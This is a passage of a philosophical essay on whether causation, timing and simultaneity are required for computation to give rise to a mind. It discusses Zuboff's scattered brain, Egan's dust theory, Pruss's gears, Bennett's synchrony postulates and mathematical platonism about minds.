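5. An attendant called Spoilar realizes that one neuron could stand in for all the others of its type. And since a neuron can't register how many times it has fired, or in what order, a single firing of each type should be enough for every possible experience. Those firings are already going on in anyone's head.

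Spoilar sees that this conclusion undermines the theory that led to it. If so little is needed for every possible experience to occur, then his experiences are no guide to the physical world, and he has no reason to trust what he has learned about brains. He decides that some of Cassander's conditions must be correct, but the story leaves open which ones.

The same can be done to the two-bit counter. Cartridges feed 0, 0, 1, 1 to one flip-flop and 0, 1, 0, 1 to the other. The flip-flops then run independently, like the clocks in the two halves of a rock, an arrangement that Chalmers's stricter definition excludes. If an engineer runs the flip-flops on different days, two unconnected lists remain. By Spoilar's reasoning, a single 0 and a single 1 would be enough for every run of every digital machine.

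The scientists' main reply to Cassander is that the brain couldn't tell. They say that if they attached a mouth to it, it would describe its experiences as happily as ever. This reply is reasonable for the wires, because what one half does still affects what the other half would report, but it is weak for the cartridges. A mouth attached to the left half would give the same report even if someone had destroyed the right half that morning, because the cartridge would go on delivering the same impulses. So after step 2, the report is no longer evidence about the brain as a whole.

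Maudlin rejects step 2. He says that before the cartridges, there were many pairs of neurons in which the second wouldn't have fired if the first hadn't. Afterwards, the second fires whatever the first does. For a functionalist, a neuron's identity depends on its role in the system, and neurons in the scattered brain no longer have roles. The scattered brain therefore has only a collection of firings, not a pattern of activity in the relevant sense. This is a good reply on behalf of functionalism, but it assumes the functionalist view that causal roles matter, so it gives Zuboff's scientists, who think that only the firings matter, no reason to care about roles.

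In their anthology *The Mind's I*, Dennett and Hofstadter follow *The Story of a Brain* with reflections that focus on what the cartridges would have to contain. They imagine that a strike shuts down all the television stations, and a company sends viewers cartridges with ten channels of invented news, weather and sport. Each cartridge only has to deliver impulses to a television set, but inventing a realistic stream of impulses from nothing would be hopelessly difficult. The practical way to get one is to film real events, and cartridges for a brain would be even harder to make than those for a television.

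This objection shows that the scattered brain would be almost impossible to invent, which Dennett and Hofstadter call only a glancing blow against Zuboff. In the story, though, the scientists find their patterns by studying paid subjects who are having pleasant experiences. The firings of the two halves match because both copy patterns from brains whose parts did affect each other. Someone who thinks a mind requires causation can say that the subjects had the experience and the scattered neurons only display its pattern, as a shadow of the clockwork counter displays a count.

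Dennett and Hofstadter also mock the last step by asking whether we could print the alphabet once, or even a single letter or dot, and then stop publishing books. They conclude that the way parts are organized in time and space matters. The joke is effective against Spoilar's single firings, since a book is more than its stock of letters. But a book's letters don't cause one another, so the comparison supports requiring order but not causation.

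### The dust theory

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham runs a software copy of himself and scrambles the order of its states. The computer skips ten seconds ahead and then calculates the states in between in reverse order, but the copy experiences the ten seconds in the usual order. Durham concludes that the flow of cause and effect in the computer isn't part of the experience. If so, the states needn't come from a computer. They could be scattered through space and time like dust, connected only by the way they fit together.

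Stepney's *Dust* disputes the experiment because the first state the computer calculates already includes memories of the ten seconds it skipped. Stepney doubts anyone could work out those memories without going through the states that produce them. Nobody knows of such a shortcut for a brain, but the two-bit counter has one, because simple division gives its state after any number of steps. A machine could therefore produce 11, 10, 01 and 00 in that order without deriving any of them from another.

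In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers posted in 2007, Egan agrees that the jump would almost certainly be impossible. A reader told him about Hashlife, an algorithm that sometimes skips huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. Egan replied that Hashlife doesn't speed up every pattern and is unlikely to help with complex ones. He included the scene because it seemed the simplest way to dramatize his idea.

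Egan suggests a version of the experiment that would be possible. The computer could first calculate all the states in the normal order, but in an obscure code, and then write them out in the ordinary code in any order. But every state would already have occurred in the right order and with the usual causes, so a critic can say that the experience happened during the coded calculation and that the scrambled output is only a replay. Egan also accepts that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's final state, and so anything it says afterwards, would be the same however the computer had carried out the calculation.

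Stepney considers the impossible jump a minor quibble, since the theory could be true even if nobody could have discovered it that way. The main objection is that the rule linking the scattered states would have to contain all the information that used to be in their sequence. With a suitable rule, one 0 and one 1 somewhere in the universe would be enough for every possible Copy, because the rule could visit them in any order. Finding that rule would take as much computation as the theory was supposed to avoid.

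A reader of *The conscious tape* made a similar point by comparing such a rule to a one-time pad, a random string that turns a message into gibberish and back. Suppose that eight measurements of a rock give 10011010. To turn these readings into the counter's run of 00, 01, 10, 11, we flip the first and last digits, so the key is 10000001, with a 1 for each digit we flip. The key 01111110 turns the same readings into the run backwards, 11, 10, 01, 00. For any string of eight digits, there is a key that turns the readings into it, so everything specific to the counter is in the key. The reader concluded that any consciousness would belong to the system that uses the key, not to the rock.

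An advocate of the dust theory can answer that the states stand in the right relation whether or not anyone finds or uses the rule, just as two distant stars have a mass ratio that nobody has calculated. Stepney assumes that something must link the states, which advocates of the dust theory deny. The objection does establish that the dust contributes almost nothing, so a theory that relies on the rule alone might as well leave the dust out.

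Some of Egan's readers objected that a sequence of states could be conscious only if the states were genuinely causally related. He answers that, on the dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. He doesn't take the theory very seriously, because he thinks the world is more orderly than it would lead us to expect, but he says he has not heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds.

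Even if causality is only correlation, as regularity theories hold, the dust probably has none. The input and output of a NOT gate differ every time the gate operates normally, including the times nobody chose to look at. A speck of dust in state 1 doesn't tend to go with specks in state 0. The pattern appears only if we select specks that fit it, and we could equally well select specks that fit the opposite pattern. If any selection were enough, Newman's objection would apply again, and five spoons could satisfy a definition of pain. So we can use Egan's account of causality to distinguish a gate from dust, provided that a correlation has to hold in cases we didn't pick.

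### Where a functionalist can stop

The argument from ordinary functionalism to the dust theory has several steps, and a critic can reject any of them. A biologist may reject the first, that a mind doesn't depend on what it is made of. Someone else may doubt that a mind's states can occur in any order as measured by outside clocks, or that a mind can exist without an environment. A critic can also accept the whole theory but doubt that the universe contains the right dust, because states complex enough for thought may occur only in things like brains. In that case, the absence of scattered minds depends on how large and varied the universe happens to be.

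The best place for most functionalists to stop following the argument is just after accepting that a mind's parts can be far apart. Half of a mind could be in one city and half in another if the halves were in constant communication. The dust theory still allows the distance but removes the communication, which was the reason for accepting the distance. This objection describes functionalism correctly, but it relies on the assumption that mental states need causal roles. Maudlin assumes the same in his answer to Zuboff, and Barnes similarly includes an active cause in his definition of computation.

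Maudlin also argues that a pain is a single occurrence, so whatever gives rise to it should be connected too, and he presumes that the connection is causal. This argument doesn't start from a definition of the mind or of computation. Zuboff's story illustrates the problem with leaving out causal connections. A second attendant, also called Spoilar, leaves his neuron in the middle of a chain of other neurons and sends the scheduled impulse through the whole chain. The firing then belongs to two patterns, the chain's and the scattered brain's, and only the attendants' schedule connects it to the second. In an ordinary brain, nobody needs a schedule to tell which firings belong together, because they affect one another.

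Closeness and simultaneity wouldn't explain the unity of an experience as well as causal links do. If two people lie with their heads touching, their neurons are near each other and many fire at the same moment, but neither person feels the other's headache. Their brains don't exchange signals as densely as the neurons within each brain do. This is probably the best reason the thought experiments offer for requiring causation, but it assumes that an experience is unified and that something physical has to unify it. Someone who thinks a mathematical rule can unify states will not accept the second assumption.

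A mind might survive a break in the causal links between its states. Suppose lightning destroys a woman in the middle of a sentence, and by coincidence an exact duplicate of her forms elsewhere at the same instant and finishes the sentence. Her last state didn't cause the duplicate's first one, but the duplicate would presumably be conscious and feel as if nothing had happened. If one such break is harmless, an advocate of dust theory will ask why a break at every moment wouldn't be harmless too.

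One answer is that the duplicate's neurons begin to affect one another as soon as they exist, so each of its experiences has the causal connections it needs. If causal links broke at every moment, no experience would have those connections. On this view, the parts of a single experience must be causally connected, but one experience doesn't have to be causally connected to the next. The duplicate would have real pains from the start, but its apparent memories of the woman's childhood would not be real memories, because nothing in that childhood helped to produce them.

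## Do duration and simultaneity matter, or only order?

If the parts of an experience must affect one another, a theory still has to specify how quickly. A signal between two parts of a mind could arrive instantly, a millisecond later or a century later, and the parts could be active at the same time or in turn. The definition of a computation specifies an order among its steps but nothing else about their timing.

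### A lifetime in one turn of a crank

Even the order need not be an order in time. In *Timeless flow of consciousness?*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020) imagines a huge system of gears that does all the computing a deterministic brain does in a lifetime, with separate gears for each intermediate result. In a Newtonian world the gears could be frictionless, perfectly rigid and perfectly meshed, so a single turn of a crank would move them all at once.

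We can build the two-bit counter this way by giving each step its own pair of gears, one for each bit, and having each pair set the next by the counter's rule. When someone turns the crank, the first four pairs move together to 00, 01, 10 and 11. The third pair shows 10 because the second shows 01, but both reach these positions at the same time. The pairs still depend on one another, unlike the lines of a printed table. If someone had set the first pair to 01, the next three would have shown 10, 11 and 00.

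Pruss argues that if a computational theory of mind is true, the full-sized machine would have many years of conscious experience without any real succession in time. So either computational theories are false or the felt flow of experience doesn't require real succession.

Brian Cutter, a philosopher who replied to the post, adds a premise to argue that computational theories are false. He holds that any stream of experience that feels exactly like a day beginning with a sensation of red and ending with a sensation of green must include a green sensation that occurs objectively later than a red one. In the gears, the computation for green isn't later than the computation for red, so by his premise the gears can't have that day of experience, even though they carry out the right computation.

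Cutter prefers this particular case to a general principle that experiences occur in the order they seem to, because general principles have harmless exceptions. For example, someone watching a distant football match sees the ball move before hearing the kick. A listener might also hear very fast notes in one order and experience them as having come in another. Cutter accepts this possibility, but finds it absurd that someone could hear a slow scale backwards while the whole experience felt exactly like hearing it forwards.

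The premise is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from brains, where causes always precede their effects. The brain activity behind the green sensation is both later than the activity behind the red one and causally downstream of it. We therefore can't determine from ordinary experience whether time or causation gives experience its order, and we need the gears because they separate the two.

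Pruss thinks the computationalist could also reply that a thing may have an inner time, consisting of the causal order of its internal interactions, which is as real as the time on an outside clock. The green sensation would then come later in the gears' inner time. Time travel gives some reason to take this idea seriously. A traveller who sees something red today, goes back a century and then sees something green has the green sensation second, although by outside clocks it happened first. Anyone who thinks such a trip is possible must either reject Cutter's premise or count inner time as objective, and if inner time is objective, the gears may satisfy the premise too. But Pruss thinks gears could have an inner time only if they formed a unified thing.

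Pruss also argues against identifying inner time with causal order. In his example, Alice is a conscious, deterministic computer. She thinks about calculus for four days, and an operator backs up her memory. On day 5 she thinks about the foundations of mathematics, which she finds very unpleasant, and on day 6 about group theory. The operator then restores the backup, so on day 7 she thinks about foundations again, exactly as before. Nothing in her computations on day 6 leads to those on day 7. But he thinks it would be rational for Alice to dread the restoration at the end of day 6, because her next experience will be unpleasant. If so, the order of her experiences doesn't come from the causal order of her computations.

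A computationalist can reply that the restored Alice continues the Alice of day 4, and that days 5 and 7 are two separate continuations of the same past. If the operator had restored the backup on a second machine during day 6, Alice would have had no obvious reason to dread what happened there. Restoring it on the same machine a day later makes no difference to either computation. If this reply is right, causal order arranges the experiences within each continuation, and only an outside clock puts day 7 after day 6. A drawback of the reply is that it makes Alice's dread something closer to sympathy.

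A reader objected that the gears couldn't compute at all, because a real switch has to lose some energy to settle into a new state instead of bouncing forever. Pruss answers that the crank holds every gear in place, and that some friction is harmless as long as one turn, with enough force, still moves everything at once. Perfect rigidity is a more serious problem because relativity rules it out. A push can't travel along a row of gears faster than light, so every causal chain in our universe takes some time. The gears are still a fair test of a theory about what minds must be like in any possible world. But Chalmers intends his claims about consciousness to hold under the actual laws of nature, so he can decline to say what would happen in Pruss's world.

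The gears show that computational theories, as usually stated, require causal order but not order in time, which physics supplies. Campero and colleagues compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the same algorithm spread out across a wall. Both preserve the order of the states, but Campero and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture, including timing, still matter. The gears have almost the same timing as the wall, since everything is there at once, but only the gears have causal dependence, so if we are inclined to treat them differently from the wall, the reason is causation.

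### Pauses and slow clocks

In an unpublished draft that Campero and colleagues quote, the philosopher Derek Shiller asks what happens if someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and leaves it for 1,000 years. Does the experience stretch over the whole period, or does the subject feel nothing during the pause? And if a computer's clock ticked only once in a millennium, would its experiences come and go with the ticks?

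Pruss (2017), in *Consciousness in transitions*, argues that if a computer is conscious because of its computing, it must be conscious while it is changing state. A digital processor alternates between changing state and holding a state until the next clock pulse. While it is holding a state, we could cool it to near absolute zero without disturbing what it is doing. It is implausible that a frozen computer is conscious, and a waiting computer is doing much the same thing. The clock itself doesn't seem to be part of the mind, because a person tapping a telegraph key could supply the pulses.

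By this reasoning, Shiller's subject feels nothing during the 1,000 years and notices no gap afterwards. A slow clock adds a shorter pause after each step. Suppose a circuit needs half a nanosecond to settle after each pulse, and a certain pain takes a billion steps. At a billion pulses a second, the pain takes one second, and the circuit is changing for half of it. At one pulse a second, the pain takes about 32 years, but the circuit is still changing for a total of half a second.

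Pruss's argument is weakest where it compares a waiting computer to a frozen one. A waiting computer would respond to a pulse, while a deeply frozen one might not, and in integrated information theory such unused abilities count even while nothing changes. The argument will therefore appeal mainly to people who already think that experience depends on activity, as Maudlin does. It also places experience in the intervals between computational steps, which is awkward for anyone who takes the formal definition as a guide, because a Turing machine goes from one configuration to the next with nothing in between.

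The idea that a very slow computation could produce experience can also seem absurd, even if the computation never pauses. In an overview quoted by a forum contributor named Vasco, a project led by Percy objects that a person with pen and paper could carry out any algorithm a conscious computer runs, and that 1,000 years of this writing would produce one moment of experience identical to the one you are having now. Vasco adds that digital computers only perform AND, OR and NOT operations, and doesn't see how any set of those could be conscious.

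Vasco's doubt applies to digital minds at any speed, and the thousand years add less to it than they appear to. Spreading one second of experience over 1,000 years slows it about 30 billion times. Electronic circuits can already change state billions of times faster than neurons react, so a mind made of such circuits might find it equally odd that anything as slow as a brain could feel pain. Slowness would be evidence against feeling pain only if one rate were specially suited to experience, and nobody has given a reason to think that one is.

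### When timing is part of the task

In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port complained that computational models of the mind have steps but no real time. They argued that thinking happens in time, so an adequate account has to describe how its processes unfold as well as which ones occur.

Van Gelder's best-known illustration is the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A governor could measure the engine's speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. The governor that engineers used has two weighted arms on a spindle, which rise as the engine speeds up and partly close the valve. The arms and the engine influence each other continuously, so there are no separate steps to put in order. Van Gelder thought minds might be more like this governor than like the one that calculates.

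Van Gelder and Port, quoted in Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration*, call it "futile" to add timing to a model that is essentially without time. Defenders of computational theories, including Andy Clark, Daniel Weiskopf and Piccinini, disagree. They say a theorist can add assumptions to a computational model about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. For example, if each step of the two-bit counter takes a millisecond, we can predict that the counter returns to 00 every four milliseconds.

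This is a good answer for predicting behaviour, but it treats timing as a fact about brains that the theorist adds to the computation. A complete account of brains would also include their weight. So van Gelder and Port's complaint shows that psychology needs to account for timing, but not that having a mind depends on it.

Some computing tasks include timing requirements. In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein begin with the ordinary picture of a computer as a device for answering questions, on which an adding machine is well designed if it gives the right sum. Campero and colleagues report that they go on to argue that in real-time computing, correct timing has to be part of the task. An airbag controller shows why this is plausible. It fails if it correctly works out that the car has crashed but does so a second too late, whereas an adding machine could be paused for 1,000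 years and still give the right sum.

Ritchie and Klein's view conflicts with medium independence, since it implies that two devices with the same differences among their states could perform different tasks. Campero and colleagues think it violates the letter of some definitions of computational functionalism but keeps the spirit, because it requires a richer notion of computation. That seems right, but the richer notion may need to include only the order of events inside and outside the computer, not their durations. The airbag must inflate before the driver's head reaches the wheel, and its deadline depends on how fast the head is moving. If the crash, the driver and the controller all ran at half speed, the bag would still inflate in time.

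The same holds for a device that must keep a rhythm. We check a pacemaker by comparing its beats with the ticks of a clock, and if we slowed both down equally, they would still match. So computational theories have good reason to keep relative duration (how the speeds of different processes compare) and drop absolute duration. A person whose brain ran at half speed in the ordinary world would drop cups and miss turnings, but a simulated brain in a simulated world can run at any speed, provided that the whole simulation changes speed together. If only the signals from the left ear arrived a second late, they would meet different signals from the right ear, and the brain would do something different.

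### Does a slower pain hurt more?

Even if a mind can run at any speed, its speed might affect how much its experiences matter. Mogensen asks whether the badness of a pain depends on how long it lasts by the clock or on how long it feels. Many people think it must depend on how long the pain feels, and they often defend this view by imagining simulations. Suppose probes in Simone's nervous system record all its activity from birth to death, and engineers later use the recordings to simulate her life. Some runs take less than an hour, and others take decades. If the simulations are conscious, every run seems to contain the same experiences, so it is natural to conclude that Simone's pains are equally bad in all of them and that clock time is irrelevant.

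Mogensen rejects two arguments for that conclusion. The first is that Simone couldn't tell the runs apart. To compare the runs, we have to decide which moments in one correspond to which in the other. If we match them by the clock, Simone could easily tell them apart, because ten minutes into the fast run she might already be at school. If we match them by how much time has passed for her, we have assumed that felt time is the proper measure. Mogensen also argues that it isn't enough for some matching to make the runs indistinguishable. In Mogensen's example, one mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and another feels the same pain for two. If we match each time t in the first with the time 2t in the second, the subject couldn't distinguish any moment from its match. But the second pain lasts twice as long, so Mogensen concludes that experiences can be indistinguishable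 in this sense without being equally bad.

A computationalist can agree that the longer pain is worse if it takes twice as many steps, because it then contains more computation. If it takes the same steps at half the speed, it is much less clear whether it is worse, and that was the original question.

The second argument is that a Turing machine has nothing that corresponds to how long it stays in a configuration, so if the mind is a computation of that kind, elapsed time should make no difference to the mind or to how bad its pains are. Mogensen replies that this "fetishizes" a known limitation of the models, and that because experience unfolds in time, we should presume that a model without time is incomplete.

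This criticism applies well beyond pain. A definition that leaves out clock time or mass is no evidence that either is irrelevant. A computationalist needs a test like the one that rules out a wire's weight, which is that changing it leaves the parts affecting one another in the same way. Slowing everything down equally does too, so the test also rules out overall speed. But this only helps people who already think experience depends on how the parts affect one another. Mogensen has shown that one argument against clock time fails, but he hasn't shown that clock time matters.

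Mogensen also doubts that we know what felt duration is. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. On one theory, time seems to slow down in emergencies because thoughts speed up relative to outside events. Mogensen finds this plausible, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts are moving faster. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, and time seems slower when there are more frames per second. More frames could make a pain worse by filling more of each second with pain and leaving less for the gaps between frames. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, closing the gaps makes the pain worse by a factor of at most 1 + y/x. With frames of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 10, the pain would be at most a third worse. He points out that this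 increase would still come from more clock time spent in pain.

One reader of Mogensen's forum post *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed doesn't make signals travel through it more slowly. It only lengthens the delays between bursts of activity, which the reader compared to periods of unconsciousness. If that is right, Simone's fast and slow runs contain the same total amount of experience even when it is measured in clock time. Someone could then accept that her pains are equally bad on every run and still measure pain in clock time. Separating the two measures would require a machine whose signals travelled more slowly, and intuitions about that machine are probably less firm.

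A pain that lasts twice as long by the clock may be twice as bad, but that wouldn't make duration a condition for having a mind, because the shorter pain is still a pain.

### Ingredients that never occur together

Most computers share their processors among many jobs, so signals that would occur together in a brain may occur one after another in a simulation of it. In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2026) argues that this could prevent the simulation from being conscious.

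His argument starts from a small theorem about time windows. Suppose that a moment of experience takes up a short stretch of time, and write ◇p for "p is true at some time in that stretch". If p and q are ever true together, then each of them is true at some time, so

◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q.

The reverse doesn't hold. If the window contains just two times, and p is true only at time 1 and q only at time 2, then ◇p and ◇q are both true. But p and q are never true together, so ◇(p ∧ q) is false. The same thing happens when the two-bit counter goes from 01 to 10. Each bit is 1 at one of those two steps, but the counter is not in state 11 at either.

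Bennett acknowledges that the logic is elementary. The gap closes if "at some time" becomes "at every time", since two things that are true throughout the window are true at the same time. It also closes if each ingredient, once it has appeared, stays until the end of the window, because all the ingredients are then present when the last one arrives.

The theorem becomes relevant to minds if we treat a moment of experience as a combination of ingredients, such as seeing a red ball while hearing a bell. Bennett sets out two rival postulates:

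- **StrongSync:** a moment is experienced only if all its physical ingredients are present together at some instant within its window.
- **WeakSync:** each ingredient must be present at some point in the window, but the moment can be experienced even if they are never all present at once.

In the version of the paper published in May 2026, Bennett renames the two postulates Chord and Arpeggio, after notes that sound together and notes that sound in turn. The theorem shows that the postulates differ, but Bennett says explicitly that it doesn't show which one is true.

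The sight of the ball and the sound of the bell seem simultaneous, but this doesn't by itself establish StrongSync, because an experience needn't have the features it presents. Seeing a round red patch doesn't require anything round or red in the brain, and Mogensen notes that an experience of something continuous might likewise have gaps. The philosopher Ian Phillips defends an exception for time, holding that an experience must have any temporal feature it represents. If Phillips is right, an experience of two things happening together must have parts that happen together. His principle is controversial, and it would rule out the harmless mismatches that Cutter allows for notes in quick succession.

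### What the brain studies measure

Bennett therefore turns to evidence from brains and cites three studies. In 2007, Lucia Melloni and colleagues recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while showing them words, some of which were hard to see because of masking patterns. Seen and missed words caused similar increases in fast gamma rhythms within individual brain areas, but only seen words briefly synchronized those rhythms between distant areas.

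In 2005, Marcello Massimini and colleagues compared wakefulness with sleep by applying a magnetic pulse to part of the brain that helps to plan movements and recording how the activity spread. In awake people, a first response at about 15 milliseconds led to a series of waves in connected areas several centimetres away. During non-REM sleep, the first response was stronger but soon died out and didn't spread.

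In 2013, Adenauer Casali and colleagues scored responses of this kind by how hard they were to compress. A response scores highly if it involves many brain areas and differs between them. Healthy people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 when awake, and between 0.12 and 0.31 in non-REM sleep or under anaesthetic.

The last two studies provide little evidence about simultaneity. The response in a waking brain is a sequence of waves, in which activity in one area leads to activity in another a little later. This is evidence that consciousness is associated with communication between areas, which supports a causal requirement at least as well as it supports StrongSync. A brain whose areas affected one another in sequence could produce a high score.

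Melloni's study is more relevant, but two areas count as synchronized if the delay between their rhythms stays constant, even if the rhythms don't peak together. At 40 cycles a second, a delay of a quarter of a cycle is about 6 milliseconds, which is long enough for one burst of firing to end before the other begins. The study also compared trials on which people saw the word with trials on which they didn't, so the synchrony could be a cause of seeing it, an effect of seeing it, or an effect of areas exchanging signals for some other reason. Neurons fire in step across much of the brain during some epileptic seizures that leave people unconscious. This shows that synchrony isn't sufficient for experience, but StrongSync is only the claim that it is necessary.

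A better test would change the timing of signals without changing what they do, and see whether experience stopped. This is hard to do in a brain because a neuron is more likely to fire if several signals reach it within a few milliseconds of one another, so spreading them out usually changes what happens next. Functionalists therefore also have a reason to care about synchrony in brains, but that reason doesn't apply to a machine that can store the first signal until the second arrives. Bennett says that the findings don't prove StrongSync, but he adopts it as a working hypothesis because he thinks they make WeakSync much less convincing. The evidence seems weaker than that, since none of the three studies separates signals that occur together from signals that merely arrive soon enough to affect one another.

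### One step at a time

Bennett measures hardware by its concurrency capacity, the largest number of parts that can be active at one instant. If a moment of experience needs n parts to be active together and the hardware's capacity is less than n, those parts are never all active at once, however long the window is. A strictly sequential machine has a capacity of one, so under StrongSync no program running on it could have an experience that needs two or more parts active at once, even if it behaved exactly like a conscious being. WeakSync doesn't rule out such an experience in a sequential machine or in an ant colony.

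Bennett adds that real machines are not perfectly sequential at the physical level, so the practical question is which scale of activity counts. A processor that runs one instruction at a time still has many transistors switching at once.

A functionalist can also reply that a sequential machine has a memory. If a processor updates the two-bit counter one bit at a time, its memory still holds both bits throughout, so both can be 1 at once. Bennett's own result about ingredients that persist implies that stored values do occur together. His conclusion follows only if an ingredient has to be an active contribution and a stored value doesn't count as one.

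This reply fits badly with Pruss's argument about pauses, because if holding a state contributes nothing to experience, stored values may not be able to supply the missing ingredients. A functionalist who wants to keep both answers could say that experience occurs when something changes, but what the experience is like depends on the stored values that guide the change. That position is consistent, though neither argument supports it.

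Updating one bit at a time also creates intermediate states. To go from 01 to 10, the processor might change the left-hand bit first, which briefly puts the memory in state 11. Under Chalmers's definition, this can still count as the counter if we label the memory only at the end of each full update. Bennett would object that the labels hide a difference in what is physically present. The functionalist will answer that the difference doesn't affect anything the counter does later.

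Bennett proposes building pairs of systems that behave alike but differ in capacity, and measuring how long a window each needs for all the ingredients to occur, and for them to occur together. Engineers could make those measurements, but the results wouldn't show which system was conscious, because both would give the same reports. The same problem arises with the ring counter and its unfolded copy.

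If simultaneity matters, computational functionalism could accommodate it. Campero and colleagues treat requirements of timing and synchrony, much like real-time computing, as additions to the notion of a computational process. A theorist could specify which parts must be active together without specifying what they are made of. But the theorist would need a reason to require simultaneity, and the unity of experience is a doubtful one. In Pruss's gears, all the computations of a lifetime occur at the same instant, including those for the morning's red and the evening's green. If the gears have experiences at all, something other than simultaneity has to determine which sensations belong to the same moment, and the pattern of dependence among the gears is the only obvious candidate.

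## Could an abstract mathematical structure be a mind?

Pruss's gears carry out a lifetime of computation without any succession in time, but they still push on one another. A theorist who drops causation too can do without the gears, or any other physical system. The argument for minds of this kind has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything with the right structure has a mind, whatever it is.
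2. Every computable structure exists as a mathematical object, even if nothing physical runs it.
3. Therefore minds exist that nothing physical runs.

Closer To Truth's *Resch's Platonic Functionalism* describes a recent version by the computer scientist Jason Resch. He considers four possibilities: no program can emulate a human brain, an emulation would not be conscious, it would be conscious in a different way, or it would be conscious in exactly the same way. Resch doubts the first because all known physical laws are computable. The second would leave consciousness with no effects and no reason to evolve, and the third conflicts with Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. He concludes that functional organization completely determines experience.

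Resch argues that if every computation exists mathematically, one of them matches the history of our universe down to each interaction between particles, and it includes people who write books about consciousness. Resch holds that these people are as conscious as we are. He asks how we know that we aren't them, and suggests that we don't need to assume a separate physical world.

All four possibilities concern an emulation running on a computer. Even if the fourth is correct, it applies only to running programs, which have causes and effects. Resch also needs the claim that the experience would remain if nothing ran the program, and his argument by elimination doesn't cover that case.

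### What would have to exist?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) defines platonism as the view that mathematical objects exist, are abstract, and don't depend on intelligent agents or their thought. The main argument for such objects comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. "Eleven is prime" seems to have the same grammar as "Evelyn is prim". The second sentence can be true only if Evelyn exists, so the first can be true only if eleven exists. Since eleven is prime, the argument concludes that it exists.

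If the natural numbers exist, the existence premise nearly follows. Kleene's T predicate assigns a number to every halting run of every program. But a number encodes a run only under a particular scheme. The number 360 stands for the countdown 2, 1, 0 if we subtract 1 from each exponent in its prime factorization, and for 3, 6, 0 if we read its digits. So a platonist does better to identify computations with relations among numbers than with single numbers. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 form the two-bit counter's loop under the rule "add 1, but go from 3 back to 0".

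The philosopher Mark Balaguer developed plenitudinous platonism, the view that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. The argument doesn't need a view this broad, because ordinary platonism already implies that the computable structures exist.

Structuralists hold that mathematics studies structures, and that a number is only a position in one. Stewart Shapiro treats structures as objects that exist whether or not anything has them. Other structuralists say that a structure exists only in the things that have it. The counter's loop exists on both views, because the four seasons also form the same loop. If nothing has ever had a particular mind's structure, that structure exists only on Shapiro's view.

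| View | Is there a structure for a mind that nothing physical runs? |
|---|---|
| Platonism | Yes |
| Plenitudinous platonism | Yes, along with structures that no program could compute |
| Structuralism, with structures as objects | Yes |
| Structuralism, with structures only as patterns in things | Only if something else has the pattern |
| Modal structuralism, which studies what would be true of any possible system with a given pattern | No, although there could be such a mind |
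| Intuitionism, on which mathematicians construct the objects they study | Only if someone constructs it |
| Nominalism, which denies that abstract objects exist | No |
| Fictionalism, which treats mathematics as a useful story | Only in the story |

None of the answers in the table establishes that a structure thinks or feels. A platonist who isn't a functionalist can believe that a mathematical object exists for every possible brain and still deny that any of these objects has a mind.

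### Reducing the machine to nothing

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, imagines a program that simulates a person and that person's whole world. Nothing inside the simulation reveals whether the computer is fast or slow, or whether it stores its numbers in binary or Roman numerals. To watch the simulation, outsiders need a second program that turns the computer's states into pictures, or a huge table with one picture for each state.

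Such a table can turn any process into any sequence of pictures, so a ticking clock and a suitable table would show the simulated world as well as the computer does. The clock is unnecessary too, because a reader can turn the table's pages at any pace. Moravec also thinks the simulated person has experiences whether or not anyone watches. He concludes that the person's world needs neither a machine nor an audience and exists as a mathematical object, and that a brain, a robot or a book is "just a way of peeking" at it.

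This is Putnam's argument about the rock, except that Moravec accepts the result. *Existence as Ascription*, another of his essays, also says that an interpretation connects the mind inside a simulation to the device outside. Anyone who requires reliable causation can reject replacing the computer with the clock, because the clock's states would stay the same if something different happened in the story.

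Moravec considers the objection that people can interact with a running simulation but not with a script. He replies that a script can include a response to every possible input, as in old textbooks that sent readers to different pages depending on their answers. An abstract program contains all its unused branches, which the printed record of a single run lacks. But something other than the list of responses has to select one, as the textbook's reader does by turning to the right page.

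Moravec also accepts a disturbing moral consequence. If simulations only reveal suffering that exists anyway, people who simulate a world full of pain aren't necessarily more wicked than novelists who write about distressed characters. Moravec thinks mistreating people in the street is worse because the consequences for our own future are harder to undo. By the same reasoning, an anaesthetic only affects which of many equally real futures the patient experiences, and the total amount of pain stays the same. Most people would probably count this against the theory, although an unwelcome moral consequence doesn't prove it false.

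The physicist Max Tegmark (2007) describes a similar reduction in *The Mathematical Universe*. A computer that simulates a universe doesn't have to compute the universe's history step by step, because it could store all of space and time at once. Physical laws make the data highly compressible, so a complete description might fit on one memory stick. Tegmark finds it absurd that the stick's existence should affect whether the universe it describes is real.

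If Tegmark is right that the memory stick makes no difference, then either the people it describes are conscious with or without it, or they aren't conscious in either case. Tegmark chooses the first option, but a functionalist who thinks minds require a running process can choose the second and still accept everything he says about the stick. Moravec's argument has the same weakness. It gives us a reason to treat the playbook and the bare mathematics alike, but no reason to think that either includes a mind.

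### Could the universe be only a structure?

Tegmark also argues more directly from the assumption that there is a physical reality completely independent of humans. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it could not use words such as "particle" or "observer" whose meaning depends on human understanding. Tegmark calls such words "baggage". Without them, the description contains only abstract items and the relations between them, which is how he defines a mathematical structure.

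Tegmark's simplest example has two items. We can call them 0 and 1 and write 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, or call them "even" and "odd" and say that even and odd make odd, while odd and odd make even. The names differ but the relations are the same, so he counts this as one structure under two descriptions.

If we likewise remove the names of the four states in the counter's loop, we are left with four items, each with one successor, so counting up and counting down are the same structure.

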